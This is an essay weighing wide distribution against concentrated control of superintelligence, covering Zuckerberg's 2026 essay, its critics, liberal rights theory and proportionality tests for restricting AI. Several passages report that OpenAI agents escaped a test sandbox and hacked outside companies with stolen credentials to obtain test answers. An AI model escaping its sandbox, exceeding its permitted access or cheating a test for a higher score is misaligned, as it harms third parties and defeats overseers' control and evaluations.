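# Balance of power or concentrated control as a way to keep superintelligence safe

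## The dispute over who should have superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could argue a lawsuit, design a drug and find the flaws in a bank's software better than the best lawyers, chemists and security engineers. No public model meets that definition in December 2026, but some people who build or follow AI expect one soon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026 that he expects people to use superintelligence within the next few years. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also that they might not.

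Supporters of wide distribution want most people and firms to have superintelligence, so that people and institutions can check one another. Supporters of concentrated control want one or a few bodies to decide who may use it and for what. They fear that wide access would let a handful of people do enormous harm, and they doubt that rival systems would restrain one that had gone wrong. Hardly anyone holds either position without exceptions. Zuckerberg, the best-known advocate of wide distribution, accepts restrictions on individuals when they are "truly required". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a frequent critic of unrestricted release, opposes a ban on models that anyone can download.

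### Basic terms

Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals that people intend it to pursue, but there is dispute over which people those should be. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define misalignment as an AI's propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms, and note that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. For example, an AI agent that finds every lawful way to evict a tenant is well aligned with the landlord who runs it but badly aligned with the tenant.

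Misuse is harm that a person does by directing an AI, as when a criminal has a model write software that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays. Misalignment can cause harm without such direction. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No criminal had directed the agents, which were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to obtain the test answers.

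A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights. The developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. One example is Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* explains that most developers who release weights withhold the complete training code and the details of the training data.

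People can use a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor use, refuse requests or withdraw access. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all work this way. Some developers also use gated access, which limits a capability to users who have been identified or approved. According to the Hindustan Times column *AI wars*, Anthropic held back its model Mythos from general release earlier in 2026 while responsible parties patched the security flaws it had exposed.

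The last term, "singleton", comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone else to thwart. Bostrom stressed that a singleton may have enormous internal variety, as a liberal state does. Concentrated control is a weaker condition. A company that alone sold access to superintelligence would have concentrated control, but it would not be a singleton as long as some government could shut it down.

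### The range of possible arrangements

The possible arrangements run from a single decision-maker for the whole world to no gatekeeper at all.

Under the most concentrated arrangement, one global authority would decide who may build or use superintelligence. Whether it would be a singleton depends on its powers. A licensing agency that member states could overrule or dissolve would fall well short. As of December 2026, no such global authority exists. In a public statement from July 2026, which Nolan quotes, AI company employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (the frontier being the most capable models of the day). A global authority would need such tools before it could do much.

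Another option is a single national or international project, in which one state or an alliance builds the strongest system itself, or takes over the companies that do, and keeps the result under official control. No government publicly runs such a project. A secret one is harder to rule out, and Amodei wrote in a post for Anthropic that the most dangerous model may be one that developers train in secret for the Chinese military and security services. The United States has moved some way in this direction without owning the companies or their models. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar. So far, the government has controlled only when models are released and which customers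 get them. The Hindustan Times columnist expects that if the companies succeed, Washington may insist on a monopoly of the most powerful capabilities.

A third possibility is that a few companies build the strongest systems and sell filtered access to them. The companies train the systems to refuse some requests, watch for abuse and close the accounts of abusers. Most people use the strongest models this way today.

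When many companies compete, they may all use the same filters, but a customer refused by one seller can try another, and no seller can set the terms alone. This kind of market also exists, at least in part. Mowshowitz listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese Qwen family in a single week of November 2026, with OpenAI's best model level with Anthropic's on one index of capability and three points behind on another. There is less competition among their suppliers. Truthout points out that model makers depend on Nvidia for advanced chips and on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud computing, so a market with many sellers of models can still depend on very few suppliers. The technologist Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, considers several closed companies much less risky than one, and would add open-weight models as well.

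At the far end, developers publish the weights of their models and anybody with enough computing power can run them. This already happens with models somewhat weaker than the best. Amodei estimated in the Anthropic post that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Many of the companies that practise it publish their weights. In October 2026, RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* described open-weight models, proprietary systems and millions of agents as already widely distributed and largely uncontrolled. It called this ecosystem a distributed superintelligence that is "already here", using the word for what many ordinary systems can do together, which does not imply that any one of them outclasses humans at nearly everything.

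Filtered access, competition between companies and downloadable weights therefore coexist in December 2026. The best models are closed, and models some months behind them are free to copy. In practice, the dispute is about whether this mixture should continue once the best models are superintelligent.

### The events of July and August 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, according to the trade news site PPC Land, Axios reported that officials in the Trump administration had repeatedly tried to restrict Chinese open models, and that other officials had stopped every attempt for fear of stifling innovation. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Critics, including the administration adviser David Sacks, suspected regulatory capture, in which safety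 rules would in practice protect the largest companies from competition.

On 24 July, a group of companies published an open letter against restricting open-weight models. The signatories concede that nobody can take back released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

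Reports of how many organisations signed range from 25 to more than 270 because the list kept growing. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 names and does not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted. News Anyway reports that 32 organisations had signed by that evening, including OpenAI, and that Google joined the next day. PPC Land gives 77 for 24 July, but its list includes Google, so the count must be from a later day. The developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August. The fullest version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gives a total of more than 270 as of 3 August and still does not include Anthropic.

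On 27 July, Amodei replied in the Anthropic post that his company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disputed the signatories' view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes its successors more capable, perhaps faster than anyone can understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. A copy of that day's list of signatories, saved on GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*),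 has 1,134 names, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison's summary of 2 August puts the number at 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed.

On the same day, Zuckerberg (2026) made the opposing case in the Wall Street Journal, in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*. He wrote that the defining question about superintelligence is "who will have access to it", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). The head of Meta and its chief scientist thus put their names to rather different messages within hours of each other, although it is consistent to want both widely shared superintelligence and a means of slowing its arrival.

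On 10 August, Zuckerberg expanded the article into an essay of about 6,500 words, the central text in the case for wide distribution. He argues that the foundation of safety is a balance of power in which no actor or small set of actors can dominate the rest. He also announces that Meta will again release some open models. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he told the reporter that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

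### Harm and domination

Participants in these exchanges conflate two questions: who can do harm with AI, and who can use it to dominate other people. A person could use a model to design a virus, release it and kill many people without ruling over any of them. A government that can watch every citizen and has replaced its police with machines could rule for decades without anything that looks like an attack.

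Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI on how free societies should adapt to AI, describes the second danger in *These Parchment Barriers*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people: soldiers and police to enforce their orders, officials to run the state, and workers to pay taxes. If machines can enforce orders and run the state, and data centres can supply the revenue, rulers may no longer have to bargain with the population. This could happen without anyone misusing a model as a criminal would.

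Amodei separates two concerns in the Anthropic post. The first is that authoritarian governments will use AI for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He considers whether a model's weights are open irrelevant to this concern. The second is misuse and misalignment, where he thinks openness matters because guardrails on open-weight models are hard to apply and release is irreversible. Zuckerberg also lists misuse and government tyranny as separate risks, but he proposes the same remedy for both and sees restrictions on what individuals can use as a step towards centralisation.

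They also classify misalignment differently. Amodei groups it with misuse, as a hazard that testers should look for before release. For Zuckerberg, whether humans keep control over AI is the ultimate question about the balance of power, so a misaligned system is one more actor that others must be strong enough to check. Much of their disagreement over remedies follows from this, because someone who sees misalignment as a product hazard will want inspections, while someone who sees it as a threat to the balance of power will want rivals who can counter it.

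A measure against one danger can make the other worse. A gatekeeper who can deny a model to a poisoner can also deny it to a political opponent. Releasing the weights frees honest users from the gatekeeper's control, but it also gives the poisoner access. Both dangers are real. The break-in at Hugging Face showed abilities that a criminal could use, and it happened inside a company that kept its models closed. That same summer, US officials restricted some frontier models and released others, with few rules and little transparency, according to Nolan. This gave a small number of people wide discretion over what everyone else could use. Anyone arguing for one of these arrangements has to weigh the harm it would prevent against the power it would give to the people enforcing it.

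## The argument that wide distribution makes superintelligence safe

Zuckerberg thinks the power of the enforcers is the greater danger. If everyone had very capable AI, he argues, people would restrain one another, and society would need few gatekeepers. His essay for Meta does not set the argument out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People's values conflict, because people would make different trade-offs on important issues.
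2. A single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in a democracy or a market.
4. They can do so only if they hold comparable power.
5. Superintelligence will be a large part of anyone's power, so the way to keep people safe is to give it to everyone.

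Zuckerberg makes the case for comparable power mostly through examples, and he qualifies it. He writes that those who protect society from attackers need "a greater balance of power and resources" than the attackers have. In practice, the police and the armed forces would have more computing power than the public, and sometimes better models. He also accepts "legal and safety boundaries" on what a personal agent should do. He seems to want rough parity among citizens and companies, under a state that is stronger than any one of them but weaker than all of them together. That is harder to arrange than giving everyone equal power.

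### Whether one system could be fair to everyone

People's values clearly conflict. Zuckerberg gives the example of a leading model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Many reasonable people favour standardised tests, and a company that builds one side of such a dispute into a system everyone uses takes that side on everyone's behalf.

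Because people's values conflict, no system can satisfy everyone, but a single system could still be benevolent. It can disappoint people without being hostile or unfair to them, as a judge can rule against a landlord without being an enemy of landlords. People would not need to agree on what the best life is. A single superintelligence could follow a procedure that both sides of a dispute accept, such as a vote, or a lottery for something they cannot share. Or it could enforce only those limits that nearly everyone supports, such as a ban on murder, and otherwise help people do what they want, which would have included writing the letter.

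Some people who expect only a handful of superintelligent systems have proposed something similar. In an interview recorded in September 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that democratic processes should decide those systems' values. He gave odds of roughly 25–30% to a future with both such processes and enforceable international agreements on AI development.

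An advocate of wide distribution can reply that someone must choose the procedure. People disagree about who should vote, what they should vote on, and which limits everyone shares. Nearly everyone agrees that nobody may poison a reservoir, but people disagree about whether an agent may help a dying person end their life. If there is only one system, whoever settles these questions settles them for everybody, and there may be nobody strong enough to correct their mistakes.

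This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The objection to a single system is now that its mistakes would be hard to undo, which can be true even if a benevolent system is possible. History gives Zuckerberg some support because, as he points out, people who hoped an enlightened absolute power would provide for them have not generally ended up safe.

The reply also applies to his own proposal. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* points out that individuals can have harmful or illegal goals, so Meta or some other institution will have to define what personal agents refuse to do. Wide distribution still lets a customer who finds one company's boundaries intolerable go to another, but this is no advantage when a boundary has to hold everywhere. For example, a rule against helping people make pathogens is of little use if one supplier ignores it.

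### The three thought experiments

Zuckerberg offers three thought experiments to show that comparable power makes people check one another. In the first, only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, which would give them an unfair advantage in court even when they were wrong on the merits. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other.

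This is plausible, but much of the benefit comes from the court. A judge with no stake in the case decides it, under rules that neither party can change partway through. Both parties are present to answer each other's claims, and the state enforces the judgment. Under these conditions, better arguments on both sides help the judge reach the right answer. Without the judge, two superintelligent advocates would have no reason to stop arguing, and their clients might resort to other means, such as force.

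Giving both sides equally capable AI lawyers may not make a trial fair, even with a judge. The software consultant Jeremy Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, notes that courts have crowded dockets and that a machine can generate endless motions and demands for documents, which may lead to what he calls "automated attrition". Serious Insights adds that equal software does not equalise money, time or evidence.

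The lawyers might also be unequal. Zuckerberg plans to offer free agents to billions of people and to auction extra computing power to those who want more, so a large law firm could outbid the person it is suing. A tenant who would otherwise have no lawyer may still gain a great deal. A court could limit the number and length of filings, but then the court would be keeping the contest fair, because parity between the parties would not have been enough.

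In the second thought experiment, only one person has a cybersecurity superintelligence and can break into almost any technical system. Zuckerberg argues that if everyone had one, the superintelligences would find and repair flaws everywhere, and the world would be more secure than it is now. This contest has no judge, so the result depends on whether defenders can repair a flaw before an attacker uses it. Daly objects that attackers pick the time and the target, while defenders have to protect everything all the time. But defenders also have an advantage, because they can copy one repair to millions of machines, and an attacker who relied on that flaw must then find another.

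Some evidence suggests that defenders need wide access to AI models. When OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, the company had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Restrictions meant to stop attackers can therefore also hinder their victims. But one successful defence does not show that defenders generally win when both sides have the same tools. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, expects software defence to have the advantage in the long run, but expects intrusions to get worse first because attackers adapt faster than organisations deploy new defences.

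Zuckerberg also relies on unequal access in the short run. He proposes that AI companies give the US government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He insists that this should not delay public release, but the proposal suggests that he expects giving everyone access at the same time to be dangerous at first.

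In the last thought experiment, a single business has superintelligence and outcompetes all the others. If every business had it, Zuckerberg expects a more dynamic economy and more widely shared prosperity. No judge watches every move in a market, but contracts, property rights and competition law still constrain firms. Losses are also limited. The owner of a failed bakery loses customers and savings but can try again. Serious Insights points out that without enforceable rules, competing interests can also lead to collusion and arms races. Superintelligent firms might find it more profitable to fix prices than to compete, and they might hide it better than human managers do.

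All three thought experiments compare a world in which one party has superintelligence with a world in which everyone has it. This comparison makes the second world easy to prefer, but it does not show that universal access is better than something in between, such as a world in which everyone has a superintelligent lawyer but only vetted security teams have the system that can break into a hospital. Daly argues that central control versus distribution to everyone is a false choice. His alternatives include regulating high-risk uses, requiring independent audits and making companies liable for harm, none of which requires a benevolent central AI.

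### Harms to people outside the contest

In court, a neutral party can hold both sides to the rules. In a race such as cybersecurity, the defender has to survive the first attack and then respond quickly. A bank that loses a day's records can restore them from a backup, fix the vulnerability and carry on. Equal access to AI helps such a defender if the first attack is not too destructive.

Some victims are not competing with their attacker. Suppose someone uses a superintelligent agent to design a contagious virus and releases it at an airport. The passengers do not know they are in danger, and even if each of them owns an equally capable agent, it will not stop them from breathing in the virus. Their agents might help design a vaccine, but testing, manufacturing and delivering it would take too long to protect the first people infected. It would have been better to keep the attacker from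 getting the materials or the AI's help.

Zuckerberg admits that there is little precedent to show how likely biological and chemical attacks are. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because such attacks are less profitable than cyberattacks. He wants governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge.

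Critics concentrate on the last point. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm that society cannot "iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Daly calls waiting for examples a terrible standard for rare but catastrophic events. Adam Thierer of National Review, quoted in The Week's *Meta*, defends allowing experimentation and dealing with problems as they arise. His approach has worked for many technologies whose first accidents were small, but it is a poor fit for a virus because the first accident could be catastrophic.

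The proposal to control materials is the stronger part of Zuckerberg's answer. A laboratory supplier that checks who is ordering dangerous material restricts far fewer people than an AI company that decides which questions about biology anyone may ask. But the supplier is still a gatekeeper, so for this kind of harm Zuckerberg himself relies on something other than a balance of power among AI users. His argument is much stronger for giving everyone superintelligent legal help than for giving everyone superintelligent help with virology.

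### Naam's plural AI and Buterin's separation of powers

Others have argued for wide distribution without claiming, as Zuckerberg does, that a benevolent singleton is impossible. In a short post, Naam contrasts two visions of a safe future. In the Singleton world, the most trustworthy people build one extremely powerful AI, and happen to do so before anyone else. (Bostrom uses the word more broadly, to include human governments.) In the Plural world, almost everyone has access to many AI models, and society is safer because so many people can defend themselves and check one another.

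Safety in the Singleton world depends on an almost flawless design and on the right people building superintelligence first. A race to build it rewards speed and money, and there is no particular reason to expect the most trustworthy competitor to win.

Naam argues mainly from history that plural societies have proved resilient and have done the most for people's freedom and well-being, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. Fear of runaway AI, by contrast, comes in his view largely from thought experiments with unproven assumptions. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who think AI is too dangerous for a plural world, and asks them for extremely strong evidence. He accepts that there would be accidents and malicious use of AI in such a world, as there were with every earlier technology.

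In the interview published in November 2026, Naam groups AI with the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He read out a papal order of 1501 that called for full control over printing presses because they could spread serious evils. Naam thinks the pope was right to fear for the Church, but not for the world. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and he remarked that people from such backgrounds often fear concentrated power far more than dispersed power. He also expects the market to keep several competing providers, because customers can easily switch between language models, whereas operating systems locked them in.

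The printing press shows that rulers call a technology dangerous when it is dangerous to them. But a press does not act on its own, and no book has let one reader kill thousands of people without much more skill and equipment. OpenAI's agents have also escaped, so some of the evidence on runaway AI is no longer hypothetical, although the escape came nowhere near a catastrophe. That should shift the burden of proof somewhat, though reasonable people can disagree about how much.

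When asked what would change his mind, Naam described a world in which "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Naming a condition is helpful, since advocates on both sides often don't, but this one is demanding. "By itself" seems to exclude a model that helps a person commit an atrocity, and "extinction" excludes an attack that kills ten million people. Someone could share all of Naam's fears about tyranny and still want restrictions well before his condition is met.

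In *Balance of power* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, draws on political theory to argue against letting big business, the state and the mob (large numbers of people acting together outside formal institutions) merge, because all three can do a great deal of good but can also be dangerous. A company that has merged with the state no longer has to fear regulators, and a government that directs the mob no longer has to fear protest.

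By that standard, the number of people who use superintelligence is only part of what matters. A billion people could have personal agents while the company that runs the agents and the government that oversees it act as one. This makes Zuckerberg's plan look less reassuring. Under it, companies would share early models and engineers with the government and help police identify people who misuse AI. Daly describes the plan as an alliance between the most powerful technology companies and the security state. It might well make critical systems safer, but it would do so by combining two powers that Buterin wants to keep separate.

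### Meta's change of position and its business interests

Meta's view of where the danger lies has changed. In 2024, Zuckerberg called open-source AI necessary for a positive future, but he also said that a significant change in capabilities might make release unsafe (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose'*). In his letter of 30 July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he still promised to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but warned of novel safety concerns and the need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

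Meta then restructured its AI work and went back to closed models, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* (2026). Safety may not have been the only reason, since Reuters attributes the change to the poor reception of Llama 4, the open-weight model Meta released in 2025.

Alongside the August 2026 essay, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a fairly small model that can run on a laptop. On 12 October, Meta began to offer its most capable models through its own online service (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later, it released the weights of a less capable but still very large model (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). This model runs on two high-end desktop computers, and its licence has some commercial limits. Meta gave it additional safety training because its weights would be open, and reported that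 it met the company's thresholds for release.

Meta thus still decides model by model what to release, much as the 2025 letter said it would. Zuckerberg's reasoning has changed more than the policy, from presenting the release of weights as a risk to manage carefully in 2025 to presenting restrictions as a step towards the concentration of power he fears most in 2026.

Many critics think the essay mainly serves Meta's business. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, links its policy proposals to the company's interests. Faster approval of data centres would help Meta expand. Export controls on chips would hold back its Chinese rivals, and looser rules on training data would help it in lawsuits over the works it trained on. Legal protection for distillation would let it learn from the models of companies ahead of it.

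Daly argues that Meta also has a financial motive, because it needs a grander story to justify its spending. It expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, while substantially all of its revenue comes from advertising. Dave Lee of Bloomberg, whom The Week also quotes, writes that Meta has no all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one. According to Nolan, Zuckerberg said in 2024 that giving away Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to models.

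The critics are probably right that the essay suits Meta, but that does not settle whether its argument is sound. Its claim that competing interests check one another only when they hold comparable power is true or false regardless of who makes it, and Naam and Buterin, neither of whom runs Meta, reach similar conclusions. Companies that favor restricting access also have commercial interests. Bernoff, in *Why I don't trust Mark Zuckerberg and his "AI future for everyone"*, observes that a leader such as OpenAI gains from limiting access to those who pay, while a laggard such as Meta gains from "empowering everyone". Dismissing arguments because they serve a commercial interest would also mean dismissing Anthropic's warnings about open-weight models.

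Zuckerberg's motives matter more where he asks readers to trust him. He promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people tell their agents, and he says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models. Daly points out that the essay gives no technical design or delivery date for the private mode, and that Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect the directors. Outsiders could test these promises only by inspecting the software and seeing whether the board ever blocks a release that Zuckerberg wants, not by reasoning about the balance of power.

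## The comparison with rights in a liberal democracy

Zuckerberg also has an argument for wide distribution that does not depend on whether it makes anyone safer. In the essay Meta published, he describes the ideal of liberal democracy as one in which people start out with every right and give up some of their freedom only for the common good. He concludes that people should likewise have personal superintelligence, meaning a superintelligent agent that works for one person's goals, with restrictions only when truly required. If he is right, anyone who wants to withhold superintelligence has to prove that this is necessary, rather than people having to prove that they need it.

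### From natural rights to a presumption of liberty

The argument goes back to the seventeenth century. In *The Second Treatise on Government*, Locke imagined people living without government, in what he called the state of nature. They could act and use their possessions as they thought fit, "without asking leave, or depending upon the will of any other man", but the law of nature forbade them to harm other people in their life, health, liberty or possessions. So unlike the people in Zuckerberg's account, Locke's people never held all rights. On his view, someone who is stopped from spreading a plague has not given up a freedom for the common good, because they never had that freedom.

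In section 7 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that people in the state of nature also have a right to punish. He reasons that the law of nature would be useless if nobody could enforce it, so everyone may punish offenders as far as is needed to deter them. He expected this to go badly, because people are too lenient towards themselves and their friends and too harsh towards their enemies. So when people form a society, they entirely give up the power to punish, while they give up their freedom to act only as far as the preservation of that society requires.

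Zuckerberg's phrase "truly required" is close to what Locke says about the freedom to act, but Zuckerberg leaves out Locke's claim that people must completely give up the power to punish. This omission affects his wider theory. Although he keeps the police and the courts, people who restrain one another with equally powerful agents are partly back in the condition that Locke thought they would want to leave. On Locke's view, a shopkeeper's agent would be allowed to identify a thief and send the evidence to the police, but not to empty the thief's bank account.

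Locke did not trust unlimited government either. He mocked the idea that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes by putting themselves at the mercy of a lion.

John Stuart Mill defended liberty without relying on natural rights. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, a rule philosophers now call the harm principle. A government that followed this rule could not stop an adult from asking an AI for a reckless diet that would hurt nobody else. But Mill also counted "a definite risk of damage" as a ground for intervention, so society could act before anyone was harmed.

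Mill, one of the best-known defenders of individual liberty, discussed a similar case, the sale of poisons. A ban would hurt honest buyers, because poisons have useful purposes, and he thought that requiring a doctor's certificate every time would make poisons too expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He accepted identity checks as long as honest people could still buy poisons, and preferred a register in which the seller wrote down the buyer's name and address, the quantity sold and the stated purpose.

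Two later American philosophers, Joel Feinberg and Gerald Gaus, made the burden of proof explicit. Feinberg wrote in *Harm to Others* (1984) that liberty should be the norm and that coercion always needs a special justification. Under this presumption of liberty, people don't have to justify using a freedom. In *Justificatory Liberalism* (1996), Gaus added that the justification for coercion must give the people being coerced reasons they could accept themselves. A regulator who restricted a model based on secret tests would have trouble meeting that condition, even if the tests were good.

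Like the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, the presumption of liberty determines which side loses if neither produces evidence, but not how much evidence is enough to overcome it.

### A standard for "truly required"

Zuckerberg does not explain how anyone would tell whether a restriction is truly required. Courts face this problem whenever a law limits a right, and many of them, including the constitutional courts of Germany and Canada, use some version of the proportionality test. The government has to show four things:

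1. The restriction has a legitimate aim, such as protecting lives.
2. It helps to achieve that aim.
3. No milder measure would achieve the aim equally well.
4. The restriction does more good than harm, counting the loss of freedom as a harm.

American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that limit fundamental rights such as free speech. This test also puts the burden on the government, but its first step is harder to pass and it has no separate final step.

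| | Proportionality test | US strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Legitimate | Compelling, meaning of the highest importance |
| Effect | The measure contributes to the aim | The measure fits the aim closely and catches few people who pose no danger |
| Alternatives | No milder measure works equally well | Usually, no less restrictive measure would serve the aim |
| Overall balance | A separate step | No separate step, though judges may weigh costs when they assess the aim and the fit |

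American courts review most business regulation under a weaker test than strict scrutiny. They uphold a rule if it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim, and the challenger has to show that it has none. The standard for restricting the use of a superintelligence therefore depends largely on whether that use counts as a fundamental right or as buying a product.

Taken literally, "truly required" covers only the third step of the proportionality test. Under that standard, a government could close every biology department in the country if that were the only way to prevent one accident a century. Zuckerberg surely does not want that, so his standard needs the fourth step too.

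### Identity checks for advanced virology help

Suppose a legislature bars AI developers from giving advanced help with making or modifying dangerous viruses until a user proves who they are and that they work at a recognised laboratory. Anyone may still ask how vaccines work or why the 1918 influenza was so deadly.

Preventing an epidemic is a legitimate aim and, in American law, a compelling one. A court would mainly want to know whether it was the real aim. If large developers had written the rule, and its main effect was to make smaller competitors pay for expensive identity systems, the government would need to explain why the court should believe that it was.

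It is harder to show that the checks would work. The government would need evidence on three points:

- **Whether the model makes an attack easier.** Researchers could give one group of novices the model and another group only textbooks and the internet, and compare how far each gets with harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills. If both groups did equally well, restricting the model would achieve little. (A later section covers the evidence on biological risk.)
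- **Whether dangerous people would fail the check.** Some would pass. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have had excellent credentials. The checks would do more against an outsider with a grievance and no laboratory.
- **Whether the same help is available elsewhere.** If an open-weight model gives equally good advice, an attacker can download it and skip the check. Since models some months behind the best are free to copy, the checks might protect people only for those months, unless developers removed the dangerous abilities before release.

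The government would then have to compare the checks with milder measures. Zuckerberg would rather control dangerous materials, for instance by having firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Testers could try to get through each system and count how often they succeeded. The checks might be unnecessary if screening stopped nearly every attempt, but the government could reasonably want both if it missed one attempt in ten.

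The checks could also be less intrusive. A university could vouch that a user is a registered researcher without telling the AI company the user's name. That would protect people's privacy better than a central list of everyone who has asked about viruses. A court should ask why the legislature did not choose this option.

Finally, the benefits have to outweigh the costs. A simple version of this step is to allow the restriction only if

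*p × H × r > C*

where *p* is the yearly probability that unrestricted access leads to an attack, *H* is the number of deaths it would cause, *r* is the share of the risk that the checks remove, and *C* is the yearly cost of the checks, also in lives.

As an invented example, suppose the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people. If the checks halve that risk, they save an average of 500 lives a year. Suppose they also slow down honest researchers, so that each year a treatment that would save 5,000 lives annually arrives a month late. About 400 people die because of each delay, so the checks are narrowly worthwhile. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10 million instead, the checks save an average of one life every two years and do far more harm than good.

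Nobody knows the probability to within a factor of ten, and perhaps not to within a factor of a thousand. The formula also leaves out things people reasonably care about, such as privacy and the unfairness of shutting out a talented student who has no laboratory. But it does show what people disagree about. Someone who opposes the checks because the probability is tiny should change their mind if trials show that novices get a lot of help, whereas someone who opposes them over privacy might accept anonymous credentials.

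A narrow rule like this would probably pass the proportionality test if trials showed a large effect and no open-weight model offered equivalent help. It would be less likely to pass strict scrutiny, because nearly everyone it delayed would be harmless. A rule that covered all biology questions would fail both tests. Better models or screening could change these conclusions within a year, so the government should have to justify the rule again regularly.

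### Right-to-compute laws

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) sets a demanding standard for government restrictions on the private ownership and lawful use of "computational resources", a term broad enough to include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. Restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", and the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) has the same wording. The act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public that less restrictive means cannot achieve.

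This test is effectively strict scrutiny. The trade group NetChoice used that term when it testified for a New Hampshire bill with the same test (NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026)). Montana's legislature also lists four interests that count as compelling: managing risk for critical infrastructure that AI controls, combating fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from data centres. The list doesn't include biological weapons, but it is not exhaustive, and a court would hardly deny that stopping an epidemic is a compelling interest.

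The act would not decide most disputes about superintelligence. It binds only state and local government and does not override federal law. A company does not violate it by refusing to answer a virology question or by asking for identification on its own initiative. A later legislature could amend or repeal it. One awkwardly worded sentence might limit the act's test to restrictions that infringe rights to property and free expression, which would leave lawyers to argue about which restrictions do.

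An earlier version of the bill would have required operators of critical infrastructure to be able to shut down the AI controlling it. The enacted version requires only a risk management policy, which the operator may write after deploying the system.

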